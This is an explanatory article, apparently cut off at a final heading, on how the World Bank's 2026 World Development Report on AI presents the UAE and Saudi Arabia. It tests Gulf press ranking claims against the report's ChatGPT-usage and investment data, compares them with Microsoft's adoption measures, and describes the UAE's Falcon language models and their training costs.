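# The UAE and Saudi Arabia in the World Bank's World Development Report 2026 on artificial intelligence

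## What the World Bank report is and why two rich Gulf states appear in it

The World Bank, the development lender in Washington, publishes its flagship World Development Report (WDR) every year on a single topic. The 2016 edition covered digital technology, and the 2021 edition covered data. *World Development Report 2026: The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* came out on 4 August 2026.

Two claims about the WDR then circulated in the Gulf press. On 7 August, the Dubai newspaper Gulf News ran Ata's *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption*, about the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Six days later, Arab News published *Saudi Arabia ranks among world's top 10 for private AI investment* (2026). Private AI investment here means the money that private investors put into AI companies. Each claim traces back to a chart or an endnote in the WDR, but whether the World Bank *ranked*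 either country depends on what kind of document the WDR is and where its country figures come from.

The WDR is about the 6.8 billion people who live in low- and middle-income countries, and its message to their governments is optimistic. These countries have too few doctors, farm advisers and skilled officials, and training more of them can take generations. AI tools that fit local conditions could spread some of that expertise in a decade, when it might otherwise take a century. In its press release, the World Bank (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of existing jobs in these countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. Another 16.2 percent of jobs could become meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7 percent it expects in rich countries. The release mentions neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia.

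The issue is urgent because AI is spreading so fast. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity took 40, and computers and the internet took 20. By contrast, middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

### Who wrote it, and whose views it represents

Gaurav Nayyar, a World Bank economist, directed the WDR and led a core team of thirteen. Two outside economists, Susan Athey of Stanford and Ufuk Akcigit of the University of Chicago, were the academic leads, though Akcigit served until the end of June. Indermit Gill, the World Bank Group's chief economist, gave overall guidance and signed the foreword. The team used several AI models to label unstructured data and tighten drafts, and says its members verified every conclusion.

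That makes the WDR a staff study. The World Bank states on the copyright page that the report's findings "do not necessarily reflect the views of The World Bank", its board or the governments on that board. It does not guarantee that the data are accurate, complete or current, and it says that citing other people's work does not mean endorsing it. This is standard legal wording for a large institution and does not imply that the numbers are bad. It does matter for headlines of the form "World Bank ranks", because the Bank has not endorsed a verdict on any country's AI sector and does not vouch for figures that the team took from elsewhere.

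Saudi Arabia helped prepare the report. Its communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, sat on the ten-member high-level advisory panel with officials from Morocco, South Korea, India and Nigeria and an executive from Google. Ten organisations hosted consultation sessions for the report team, including the Saudi Competitiveness and Business Center and the World Bank Group's own Knowledge Hub in Saudi Arabia. Alswaha's ministry, MCIT, highlighted those sessions in its statement on the report. The acknowledgments also list many organisations that gave input. Thirteen of them, including the AI company Humain, are labelled "Saudi Arabia", and none is labelled "United Arab Emirates".

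The acknowledgments show that Saudi officials and companies had access to the report's authors, which readers should know when weighing the Saudi government's enthusiasm for the result. The panel's role was advisory, and the acknowledgments give no sign that any government edited the text. A seat on the panel also could not have moved Saudi Arabia up the investment list, because Stanford University compiled it.

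### Adopt, adapt, advance

The WDR describes three ways a country can benefit from AI. A country can *adopt* existing tools, *adapt* them to its own languages, laws and needs, or *advance* the technology. The World Bank defines advancing on page 2 as building frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) and the infrastructure that powers them. Each step costs more and needs more skill than the one before.

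The report's example of adoption shows how it can go wrong. A tool to support medical decisions, trained on data from high-income countries, was used in Nigeria and recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned what doctors order in places with plenty of laboratories. The report still advises countries to start with adoption, provided they have reliable electricity, internet access and people who can read, but it doesn't expect off-the-shelf tools to be enough.

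The WDR's example of adaptation is a farming application that advises on when to sow. Developers give it local data on crops, soil and seasons so that the advice suits each farmer's field. They don't have to build a large model, because they can start from an open one, which anyone may download and modify, and add this data and knowledge of the local problem. The WDR expects developing countries to gain the most from adaptation, and in the foreword Gill calls adaptation the mainstay of the strategies it recommends.

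The report's example of advancing is training a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) from scratch so that it works better in a local language. Page 2 mentions the UAE's Falcon models here, along with Sarvam AI from India and InkubaLM, which the company Lelapa AI trained directly in five African languages.

The WDR uses the term "advancing" somewhat inconsistently. Page 2 defines it as developing frontier models, with enormous data centres and world-class researchers. But the examples a paragraph later qualify because their makers trained them from scratch for local languages. A model for five African languages is hardly competing with the systems on which American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. So when the WDR cites a country as an example of advancing, the reader can conclude that someone there trained a model from scratch, but not how close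 that model comes to the best in the world.

According to the World Bank, building frontier models is not a realistic goal for most developing countries any time soon, mainly because of the cost. The Bank expects five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone.

World Development Report 2026 takes the danger of depending on foreign AI seriously but doubts that governments can buy independence, even at a high price. A country with its own data centre still has to get its chips from a major foreign supplier, and if many countries each build a separate national system, none of them gets the lower costs of a world market. The report favours combining open models with computing centres shared with neighbouring countries. In the foreword, Gill adds that governments should buy from several countries and make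 sure they can swap one supplier for another.

Countries can still advance later. The WDR's example of patience is Malaysia, which spent decades assembling and manufacturing computer chips before it began designing them. In 2025 the Malaysian company SkyeChip launched the first 7-nanometre chip designed in the country.

### Two high-income countries in a study of poorer ones

The World Bank classes both the UAE and Saudi Arabia as high-income economies, so neither is part of the report's intended audience. But in the foreword, Gill offers the WDR's strategy to low- and middle-income countries "and even small high-income economies", without saying which ones he means.

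The report's overview, which condenses the whole study into about forty pages, uses the UAE as both an example and a point of comparison. It cites the country as an example on page 2 and again on page 14, where it credits the UAE with developing the Falcon family of models for Arabic. A chart on page 12 compares the five American companies' planned spending of $775 billion with the annual output of various national economies, including the UAE's, which is $572 billion and appears between Thailand's and Viet Nam's. The chart includes the UAE's economy only to show how large $775 billion is, not to illustrate anything about Emirati AI.

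Saudi Arabia appears less in the overview, and only in the endnotes. One endnote, on page 33, lists the fifteen countries with the most private AI investment in 2025, with Saudi Arabia tenth. Another, on page 34, records that both Gulf states answered a survey on governments' use of AI. The World Bank sent the survey to authorities in 129 economies, and 57 completed its core module. The overview's charts show the two countries' answers only as part of an average for 33 "higher-income economies".

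Nayyar went further in an interview with the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National for a story on publication day. Fitzgerald's *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI* reports that he offered both Gulf states as case studies of an economy that moves from adopting AI to advancing it. The phrase "case studies" appears in Fitzgerald's paraphrase. After a line about Falcon, the story quotes Nayyar directly on a narrower point, that models trained from scratch on local languages and dialects now do better in those languages than "some of the other models".

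This is the most direct support that either country has from the WDR's leadership. It comes from the person best placed to give it and is stronger than anything in the overview. A case study of moving from adopting to advancing would show which tools a country took up, what it learned from them and what it then built. Malaysia's chip industry gets a short version of this. The UAE gets only the end point, Falcon, without the steps that led to it, and the overview has no example of advancing for Saudi Arabia. The boxes that cover single cases at more length deal with places such as Poland, Bangladesh, California and China, and no box title mentions a Gulf state.

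### A ranking and a mention

To rank countries, an organisation chooses what to compare and which indicators to use, collects them in the same way for every country, combines them into a score by a published rule, and takes responsibility for the result. The World Bank produces indices that score countries by a common method, including its GovTech Maturity Index, which covers governments' use of digital technology. The WDR uses data from that index in a chart about government information systems.

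The WDR's contents pages list nine chapters, seven shorter "spotlights" and dozens of charts, but no overall ranking of countries. Some charts and notes do rank countries on one measure at a time, often using data from other sources. Middle East AI News' *World Bank report refers to UAE's AI progress* is warmly favourable to the UAE but acknowledges that the World Bank does not frame the study as a ranking exercise. It puts the country in the top 20 for ChatGPT use, whereas Ata puts it in the top 10.

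If Saudi Arabia is tenth on a list that runs from most to least, it is accurate to say that it ranks tenth, and a headline that gave the measure, the year and the source of the data would be hard to fault. The problem is treating a place on one list as the World Bank's judgement of a country. A single-measure list depends heavily on choices that the reader never sees, such as which countries the data cover and whether the compiler adjusts for population. A composite ranking also involves choices, but its makers have to explain and defend them. When a report borrows a list from another source, questions about those choices are for whoever compiled it.

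Many of the WDR's country figures come from the AI Index, a yearly compilation of statistics on AI research, investment, talent and more from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026) lists the data behind each of the WDR's charts so that others can check them. It gives the 2026 edition of the AI Index as the source for two charts, one on where top AI talent goes and the other on the shrinking share of notable new models that are open. The endnote that ranks Saudi Arabia tenth for investment is based on the same edition. The ChatGPT figures come from web-traffic data sold by the firm Semrush.

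Stanford gathers many of the AI Index's numbers from other organisations. Its measure of AI workers moving between countries, for instance, counts them per 10,000 members of the networking site LinkedIn. Such a figure passes from LinkedIn to Stanford to the World Bank before a newspaper prints it, and each recipient can drop a qualification that came with it.

Gulf readers had also seen similar numbers before August. In April, The National's *UAE among top nations in AI adoption and talent retention* (2026) reported that more than 80 percent of employees in the UAE and Saudi Arabia used AI at work at least semi-regularly, compared with 58 percent worldwide. India, China and Nigeria had also passed 80 percent. The article appears to cover the same edition of the AI Index that the WDR cites. When a Stanford figure reappears in the WDR four months later, the World Bank is repeating the earlier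 measurement rather than making a new one.

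## The UAE's place in ChatGPT use

The WDR places the UAE among the 20 countries with the highest estimated number of ChatGPT users per internet user. Figure 4.11 (page 132) shows these countries alongside the 20 biggest exporters of AI-enabling goods, such as computer chips and data-centre electronics. Eight countries are in both groups: China, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, Sweden, Belgium, Canada and Switzerland. The UAE is one of the 12 countries in the ChatGPT group only, and Saudi Arabia is in neither group.

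The World Bank uses the chart to argue that the countries where AI spreads fastest are often those that earn money from its supply chain. The UAE doesn't support that argument, since it uses ChatGPT heavily but isn't a top exporter. Page 132 places the UAE somewhere in the top 20 for ChatGPT use, but neither the chart nor the text around it gives a rate or a rank for any country, apart from a note about China.

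### Top 10 or top 20

The top-20 place reported in Middle East AI News matches the chart, but the top-10 place reported by Ata does not. If Ata made a mistake, the chart's layout may explain it. The chart lists the twelve countries that are only in the first set in a column, starting with Luxembourg, and the UAE is on the tenth line. Someone who read the column as a ranking would conclude that the UAE came tenth. This is an inference from the layout, and Ata may have had another basis for the claim.

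The UAE is on the tenth line, but the column leaves out the eight countries in the overlap, so the line number isn't its rank. If the twelve lines run from the highest rate to the lowest, the UAE is thirteenth at best. It is behind the nine countries listed above it, as well as Singapore and the Netherlands, whose rates are among the highest anywhere, and China, to which the WDR assigns 53 percent. If the lines are in some other order, the UAE's position in the column doesn't show how it ranks.

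The chart's ChatGPT figures come from a World Bank working paper, *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang 2025), which tracked visits to the 60 most popular generative AI websites up to mid-2025. Yan Liu is also an author of the WDR. The paper's text and tables give no value for the UAE or Saudi Arabia, but they include enough data on other countries to test the "top 10" claim.

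One table lists the 30 economies with the most ChatGPT visits per internet user in April 2025. Visits per internet user are the product of two other numbers:

visits per internet user = (ChatGPT users ÷ internet users) × (visits ÷ ChatGPT users)

The first term on the right is the measure in Figure 4.11. In Denmark, for example, 42.4 percent of internet users used ChatGPT, and they visited it an average of 8.7 times that month, which makes 3.7 visits per internet user. Neither Gulf state is on the list. Greece is last with 2.3, so the UAE had about 2.3 or fewer if the ranking covered it.

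Israel ranked tenth among the listed countries, with a user share of 37.1 percent, so the UAE would have needed a higher share to reach the top 10. The UAE had no more than about 2.3 monthly visits per internet user, so with a share that high, its ChatGPT users would have averaged roughly 6.2 visits a month or less. This is below the high-income average of 8.0 and the lowest figure among the 30 listed economies, 6.8 in Greece.

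Based on the table, a top-20 place would require a share of about 33 percent, which implies about seven visits per user, close to the figures for Greece and Croatia. The UAE's actual rate is unknown, but these numbers make a top-20 place plausible, while a top-10 place seems unlikely.

Figure 4.11 doesn't quite match the table. Czechia had a user share of 35.9 percent in April 2025, more than Sweden (34.7), Canada (31.6) or the United States (28.9), yet the chart puts those three in the top 20 for adoption and leaves Czechia out. The table's figures for April 2024 don't match the chart either. They put the United States ahead of Czechia, as in the chart, but they also put Czechia ahead of Israel and Estonia, which are both in the chart's top 20. The chart may use another month or an average over several months. In any case, countries in the middle of this list change places easily.

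Outsiders can't settle the matter because the country data belong to the web-traffic firm Semrush, whose terms don't allow the World Bank to publish them. In their data listing, Nayyar and colleagues name the charts that readers can rebuild, and Figure 4.11 is not among them. Pilipentseva and Singh (2025) independently ran the working paper's code on a new computer and reproduced every chart and table, using restricted data that its authors gave them. Their World Bank review has the same title as the paper, *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* Their check shows that the code turns Semrush's numbers into the published ones, but it doesn't test whether Semrush's numbers are right.

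The Semrush data, which end in May 2025, were also fifteen months old when the Gulf press reported the UAE's place in the present tense. A country's place can change a lot in that time. Among the 30 economies in the table, Lithuania rose from twelfth by user share in April 2024 to third a year later.

### How web traffic becomes a rate of use

Semrush buys or collects records of the pages that large panels of people visit, and adds data from server logs and from tracking codes that websites embed. These sources cover about 25 billion web addresses a day, which is a sample of the world's browsing. Semrush uses its own unpublished machine-learning models to estimate each site's total monthly visits and "unique visitors" from this sample. It assigns each visit to a country by the visitor's internet address.

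Liu and colleagues downloaded these estimates in June 2025. They used traffic to ChatGPT's current web address for April 2025 and to its old one for April 2024. They avoided the months around the change of address in May 2024 because Semrush counted some visits twice then. They treated each unique visitor as one ChatGPT user.

The last step is to divide by the number of internet users, which Liu and colleagues took from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. They warn that the definition of an internet user varies between countries, so the result is a broad indicator. In April 2025, the result was 9.5 percent worldwide, with averages of 24.3 percent in high-income countries and 0.7 percent in low-income countries.

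The method has weaknesses, but it treats every country in the same way, costs far less than surveying 150 countries, and records what people do instead of what they remember doing. In an earlier study, Liu and Wang compared Semrush's estimates with Google search trends, app downloads and other traffic data and found that they agreed well. A good deal of error would not erase a gap as wide as the one between 24.3 and 0.7 percent, but it might erase a gap of one or two points between the tenth and the thirteenth country.

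### Devices, travellers and private networks

Liu and colleagues don't define "unique visitor". In web analytics the term usually means a distinct browser or device, because a website can recognise a returning browser much more easily than a returning person. Someone who uses ChatGPT on a laptop at work and a phone at home can therefore count as two users.

Two imaginary countries have 1,000 internet users each. In the first, 200 people use ChatGPT, each on both a phone and a laptop. Semrush counts them as 400 visitors, which gives a rate of 40 percent instead of the true 20 percent. In the second, 300 people use ChatGPT, each on one device, so the rate is correctly measured at 30 percent. The first country ranks higher, although the second has 50 percent more ChatGPT users.

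Singapore's result suggests that something like this happens in practice. Liu and colleagues report a user share of 75.2 percent for Singapore in their table and round a similar figure to 80 in their text. That would mean that at least three-quarters of Singaporeans online, including children and pensioners, used ChatGPT in April 2025. Microsoft's estimate for around the same time, which covers several chatbots and only people of working age, was 58.6 percent.

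Double counting probably raises the UAE's rate too, since people in rich countries tend to own several devices. Its effect on the UAE's rank is harder to guess, because nearly all the other countries in the top 20 are also rich. The UAE gains places only if its people use ChatGPT on more devices than Danes or Australians do.

Travellers cause a different problem, which matters more for the UAE than for most countries. A tourist in Dubai who opens ChatGPT on the hotel's wireless network has an Emirati internet address, so Semrush would add the visit to the UAE's total, but the country's count of internet users covers only residents. If 50 visitors used ChatGPT during the month in the first imaginary country, one device each, its rate would rise from 40 to 45 percent even though residents' use had not changed. No published figure gives the size of this effect in the UAE.

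Virtual private networks (VPNs) also make the count less accurate. A VPN routes a person's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the website receives the server's address instead of the person's. A UAE resident connected through London counts as a user in the UK, while someone abroad connected through Dubai counts as a user in the UAE, so the UAE's count could be too high or too low. Liu and colleagues note that this distorts the figures for small and offshore economies the most, because a modest number of misplaced users is a large share of a small total.

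### The 53 percent for China

China's place in the top 20 has a different basis from every other country's. Few people there use ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues' data show 47 million visits from China in April 2025. Even if each visit came from a different person, that would be only a few percent of the country's more than one billion internet users. A strict count would put China near the bottom of the list.

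The WDR team therefore used an estimate for China instead of the measured rate. According to the note under Figure 4.11, they set the rate at 53 percent based on estimates of how many people there use other AI platforms. The note doesn't identify those estimates. The estimates can't have come from the web traffic in Liu and colleagues' paper, which shows a total of 188 million visits from China to all the chatbots in the study, about a fifth of the American total. Semrush captures little of China's web traffic in any case, because its coverage is weakest for people who arrive from search engines other than Google, especially Baidu, the main Chinese one.

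China's imputed figure counts users of DeepSeek, Doubao and its other chatbots, while the other countries' figures count only ChatGPT users. A French user of Le Chat or an Emirati user of Google's Gemini is left out unless they also use ChatGPT. It is reasonable to want China in a chart about AI adoption, but including it this way affects the ranking. At 53 percent, China is second, behind Singapore and just ahead of Luxembourg (52.7 percent in April 2025). Every country with a lower rate, presumably including the UAE, moves down one place, and the country that would have been twentieth drops off the chart. China is also the only country in the top 20 that is not high-income, so without the imputed figure the WDR's list of leading adopters would consist entirely of rich countries.

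### Other chatbots and frequent users

ChatGPT had 77 percent of the traffic to the 60 sites in April 2025, down from 89 percent two years earlier. It was a fair stand-in for chatbots in general in most countries at that time, but in May 2025 its share was above 80 percent in Germany and France and 28 percent in China. Where people use several tools, a count of ChatGPT users understates how many people use AI. The working paper doesn't publish ChatGPT's share in the UAE.

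Web traffic data also misses AI that people use without visiting a chatbot's site. If a bank in Abu Dhabi builds an assistant that connects to OpenAI's models through a programming interface, its customers' use of the assistant doesn't appear in Semrush's data. The same is true of AI inside office software or a phone's built-in assistant. Semrush captures only some of the traffic from mobile apps. Liu and colleagues cannot measure this gap, but they expect it to widen as companies build AI into more products.

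A user share also counts a person who tries ChatGPT once in April the same as one who works with it every day. Malta's user share in April 2025 was 36.4 percent, below Ireland's 41.2 percent, but Maltese users visited 12 times a month and Irish users 7.7 times. Malta therefore had more visits per internet user, 4.4 against Ireland's 3.2, and ranked third in the world while Ireland ranked twelfth. The UAE is in the chart's top 20 for the share of people who use ChatGPT but outside the working paper's top 30 for visits per internet user. If both results hold for the same month, a fairly large share of the UAE's internet users use ChatGPT, but not especially often.

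### Why Microsoft puts the UAE first

Seven weeks after the WDR came out, the UAE did better in Microsoft's ranking of countries by AI use. *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) reported that it had widened its lead over second-placed Singapore. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports AI use in the second quarter of 2026 as 73.3 percent in the UAE, 64.3 percent in Singapore and 18.8 percent worldwide. Saudi Arabia climbed from 30th to 25th, the biggest rise of any country that quarter.

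Microsoft has ranked the UAE first since 2025, when it began estimating the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. At first the UAE led Singapore by only 59.4 percent to 58.6. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put the UAE at 64.0 percent for the second half of 2025, and its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put it at 70.1 percent in March 2026, almost seven points above Singapore.

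The 2025 figures are the ones to compare with Figure 4.11 because they cover roughly the same months as the Semrush data. The passage of time therefore can't explain why the UAE is first on one list and somewhere in the top 20 on the other. The difference must come from the method, which *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

Microsoft first calculates the percentage of Windows users who use AI. It uses diagnostic data from those who agree to share it to see whether they visit ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, its own Copilot and other AI sites. It leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month, who would otherwise pull the rate down.

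In some countries, particularly in parts of Europe, most users refuse to share their data. Microsoft then mixes the country's own rate with the global average, giving the average more weight when fewer people share. For example, if 40 percent of a country's observed users use AI, the global figure is 20 percent, and people there share data half as often as the world average, Microsoft would record 30 percent. The adjustment prevents a small sample from producing an extreme result, but it also lowers the figure for countries where AI use is high and few people share their data.

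To get from Windows users to everyone of working age, Misra and colleagues estimate how many computers and tablets each country has per person aged 15 to 64 and convert this into a factor between 0.1 and 1. Countries in the top tenth for devices all get a factor of 1, as if everyone there had a device.

Microsoft adds phone use last, and this is where its data are thinnest. It doesn't observe AI use on phones, so it assumes that the ratio of mobile to desktop AI use is the same as the ratio for all web traffic. It then adds the desktop and mobile shares and subtracts an estimate of the people who are in both. If 30 percent of a country's working-age people use AI on a computer and mobile traffic is half of desktop traffic, the mobile share is 15 percent, the overlap is 4.5 percent (30 percent of 15), and the total is 40.5 percent. If mobile traffic is instead one and a half times desktop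 traffic, the total is 61.5 percent.

Misra and colleagues say that these assumptions are hard to validate. They say the overlap is probably larger than they estimate, because people who use AI on one device are more likely to use it on another, so the totals may be slightly too high. In its report on 2025, Microsoft, which sells one of the products counted, calls the measure the strongest available for comparing countries but acknowledges that it isn't perfect.

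Several of these choices could give the UAE a higher rank than it has in Figure 4.11. Microsoft counts more chatbots, so it includes people who use Copilot at work but never open ChatGPT. Blending with the global average may lower the figures for competing European countries. Misra and colleagues rank only countries with at least two million people, which excludes Luxembourg, Malta, Iceland and Estonia, all in the WDR's top 20.

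Age, on the other hand, should work against the UAE in Microsoft's measure. The country has few old people because so many of its residents are foreigners who came to work. This helps it in a count per internet user, since European countries have many older people who are online but rarely use chatbots. Microsoft counts only people up to 64, which removes that advantage, and the UAE still comes first. Misra and colleagues' main objection to the World Bank's measure is that dividing by internet users ignores the third of humanity without a reliable connection. That doesn't explain the difference either, because it matters a great deal in Chad but hardly at all in the UAE.

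Without the UAE's separate values for desktop use, devices and mobile traffic, nobody outside Microsoft can tell which of these choices matters most. The two methods also rank many other countries differently. France, Spain and the United Kingdom were fifth, sixth and eighth on Microsoft's 2025 list, but none is in the WDR's top 20 for adoption. Lithuania had the third-highest ChatGPT share in Liu and colleagues' table for April 2025 but was not in Microsoft's top 30. Misra and colleagues describe the UAE and Singapore as outliers, since most high-income countries in their data fall between 25 and 45 percent.

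Microsoft's figures make Saudi Arabia's absence from Figure 4.11 look like weaker evidence of low AI use. Middle East AI News' *UAE leads world in AI adoption rates* reports a Saudi rate of 23.7 percent in the first set of results, compared with 26.3 percent in the United States and a world average of about 15 percent. The same outlet's *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption* reports a Saudi rate of 26.2 percent for the second half of 2025. These rates are far below the UAE's but not far from that of the United States, which is in the WDR's top 20.

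### Asking employees

The AI Index survey of AI use at work makes the two Gulf states look alike. The other two measures set them well apart.

| Measure | Who counts as a user | Share of whom | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, Figure 4.11 (data to May 2025) | A unique visitor to ChatGPT | Internet users | In the top 20 | Not in the top 20 |
| Misra and colleagues, for Microsoft (to mid-2025) | An estimated user of any of several AI tools | People aged 15 to 64 | 59.4%, first | 23.7%, not in the top 30 |
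| AI Index survey | An employee who reports using AI at work at least semi-regularly | Employees who took part | Over 80% | Over 80% |

A survey of workers can capture AI use that web traffic data can't, such as AI inside a company's own software. But it relies on people's memories and on what they count as AI, which may include a translation app or a spam filter. It also leaves out people without jobs, including most students, who are among the keenest users of chatbots, and many people who use no AI at all.

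Such a survey can be far from representative of a whole country, as India and Nigeria show. Both also passed 80 percent, but by Liu and colleagues' count, only 4.7 percent of internet users in lower-middle-income countries, the group to which both belong, used ChatGPT in April 2025. The survey's later date and its inclusion of other chatbots can't explain so large a difference. A more probable explanation is that the employees who answered were disproportionately people with office jobs and good internet connections, who make up a small part of the Indian or Nigerian workforce.

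The same thing may have happened in the Gulf. Both countries employ millions of migrants in construction, transport and domestic work. If the survey mostly reached office staff, it compared people in similar jobs, such as accountants in Riyadh and Dubai, who may well use AI about equally. Microsoft's estimate measures AI users as a share of everyone of working age, including Saudis who are studying or out of work. On that measure, the two countries were almost 36 percentage points apart in 2025.

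## The Falcon models as an example of building AI from scratch

The UAE uses ChatGPT heavily, but the WDR cites Falcon as evidence that the country also produces AI. Falcon is a family of language models from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi. Page 2 of the overview presents it as an example of advancing, alongside models trained from scratch. Falcon is less prominent in the later chapters.

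On page 75, the World Bank lists eleven organisations that release open models, including TII, Alibaba, Google and Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence. The list is part of an argument that adopting and adapting AI costs far less than building it, because others have already paid for good models. The World Bank includes Falcon here as a model that other countries can adapt.

In a discussion of languages that existing models handle badly, World Development Report 2026 credits TII with developing the Falcon models and then training them further on Arabic and its regional dialects (page 88). A box on page 89 explains what it takes to build a model from scratch, using India's Sarvam AI as the example, and the report uses Sarvam again on page 101.

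The only praise for Falcon on pages 75 and 88 is its inclusion. Neither passage gives test scores or compares Falcon with other models. The source for page 88 is a May 2025 TII press release whose headline calls Falcon-H1, then the newest generation, "best-in-class", a description the World Bank did not repeat.

Middle East AI News nevertheless describes Falcon as one of the WDR's few examples of an emerging economy building models from scratch instead of adapting existing ones. Page 2 of the WDR supports this, although "emerging" doesn't fit a high-income country like the UAE. Page 88 describes adaptation instead, but the two pages are compatible because "Falcon" covers many models. TII built its general models from scratch, mostly on English text, and made its Arabic models by training general ones further.

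### From the first Falcon to Falcon-H1 Arabic

TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026) describes the institute as the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. The council is a government body, so Falcon is a public project.

TII unveiled the first Falcon in 2023 as an open model. That November, the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2023) announced a pilot on TAMM, the emirate's platform for government services. AI71, a company the research council had just launched, supplied the models.

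TII added Arabic to the Falcon series later, launching Falcon Arabic in May 2025. The New Arab's *UAE unveils new Arabic-language AI model, expands Falcon project* reports that the UAE said at the launch it was proud to "finally" bring Arabic to Falcon. In its press release, TII called the model the first Arabic one in the series. TII announced Falcon-H1 at the same time, and followed it in January 2026 with Falcon-H1 Arabic and a small reasoning model, Falcon-H1R. In October 2026, *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) presented a model for the UAE's dialect.

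### How Falcon-H1 works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most models, including those behind ChatGPT, use a mechanism called attention, which compares each token with all the tokens before it. This lets the model find a name or number from many pages earlier, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many.

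State-space layers instead keep a running summary of fixed size and update it with every new token, so a text twice as long takes only twice the work. Because its size is fixed, the summary can lose details. Falcon-H1 runs attention and state-space mechanisms side by side in each layer and combines their results.

TII's engineers tested how to divide a model's capacity among attention, state-space processing and the ordinary computation that follows. According to their technical report, *Falcon-H1* (2025), they split the capacity of a small trial model into eight parts and tried all 21 possible ways of sharing them out. The best results came from giving attention one part, the least they tried.

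The benefit is speed on long texts, which lowers the cost of running a model but doesn't improve its answers. In its own tests against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, TII found that Falcon-H1 processed long inputs up to four times as fast and generated long outputs up to eight times as fast. On short texts, the Alibaba model was slightly faster. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports a smaller advantage for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which produced 20 to 100 percent more text per second than Qwen3-8B when answers were long and the computer was serving many requests at once.

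### What the training data contain

Falcon-H1 comes in six versions, ranging from 0.5 billion to 34 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). TII trained the smaller versions on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter version on about 12 trillion, and the largest on about 18 trillion.

Most of the raw material was English. After filtering, TII had about 11 trillion tokens of English web text and a little over 3 trillion in all other languages combined, of which it used only part. The models support 18 languages, including Arabic, although the smallest version supports only English. In its section on multilingual data, *Falcon-H1* gives the number of languages besides English as 17 but lists only 16, omitting Arabic. This is probably a mistake, but one that a team building a model mainly for Arabic would have been unlikely to make.

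TII built Falcon-H1 from scratch in the sense that it trained every parameter itself, but it didn't collect all the training text. The English web pages came from FineWeb, a public dataset. By the end of training, 52 percent of the largest model's training mix was text that other AI models had rewritten to make it clearer and denser, and some of those models came from outside TII. The share of raw web pages had fallen from 40 percent to under 15 percent. This approach uses scarce good text efficiently, and it also makes a "homegrown" model dependent on other developers' open work.

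### The cost of starting from scratch

Box 3.1 of the WDR sets out four ways to make a model fit a country. The cheapest is usually fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with a small specialised dataset. *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned the Saudi model ALLaM to write in the Hijazi and Najdi dialects by training small added modules instead of the whole model. A second way is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

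Continued pretraining goes further, teaching an existing model new knowledge from a large body of text. Nearly 200 people from more than 60 institutions worked on Latin America's Latam-GPT, which started from Meta's Llama 3 in this way. Building from scratch needs the most data, computing power and specialised staff. The Indian government gave Sarvam access to more than 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, and in February 2026 the company launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. A newspaper headline in the World Bank's reference list gave the likely grant as 220 crore rupees, or about $26 million.

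TII built Falcon Arabic through continued pretraining of Falcon 3, a general model with 7 billion parameters, on 600 billion more tokens of Arabic, multilingual and technical text, according to Middle East AI News' *TII announces new Arabic AI model family*. TII's paper, *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic* (2025), recommends extending an existing model as a practical option for organisations with small budgets.

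TII also added 32,000 Arabic tokens to the model's vocabulary. A model trained mainly on Latin-alphabet text tends to break Arabic words into many fragments, which can hide how the words are built. A sentence split into 40 tokens instead of 20 also takes more computation and fills twice as much of the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

For a general audience, TII's *UAE-built Arabic AI model outperforms systems twice its size* presents the next model, Falcon-H1 Arabic, as designed "from the ground up" for Arabic speakers instead of adapted from English. TII's technical announcement, *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026), suggests that training began from Falcon-H1's parameters, though it never states this outright. It says that training on about 300 billion tokens, a nearly equal mix of Arabic, English and multilingual text, "preserved" the abilities of Falcon-H1,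 and a model can only preserve abilities it already has. In addition, 300 billion tokens would be very little for training a strong model of this size from scratch.

The table compares the two stages, assuming that each Arabic version received the full 300 billion tokens.

| Version | Tokens to build Falcon-H1 | Further tokens for the Arabic version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 2.5 trillion | About 300 billion | 8 to 1 |
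| 7 billion parameters | About 12 trillion | About 300 billion | 40 to 1 |
| 34 billion parameters | About 18 trillion | About 300 billion | 60 to 1 |

These ratios allow a rough cost estimate. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token, or 3.6 × 10²⁴ for the largest Falcon-H1. An H100 chip that manages 400 trillion calculations a second would need about 2.5 million hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost $5 million. The Arabic stage would cost a sixtieth of this, or about $84,000.

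Both figures leave out salaries, data preparation and failed experiments, which can cost much more than the final run. By comparison, Sarvam's six months with 4,000 chips come to about 17.5 million chip-hours, although that covered two models and presumably much trial and error. Still, the estimate shows why so many countries start from someone else's model. It also shows how much less Falcon-H1 cost to train than frontier models, which according to the World Bank cost hundreds of millions of dollars each.

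### Whether local training produces better Arabic

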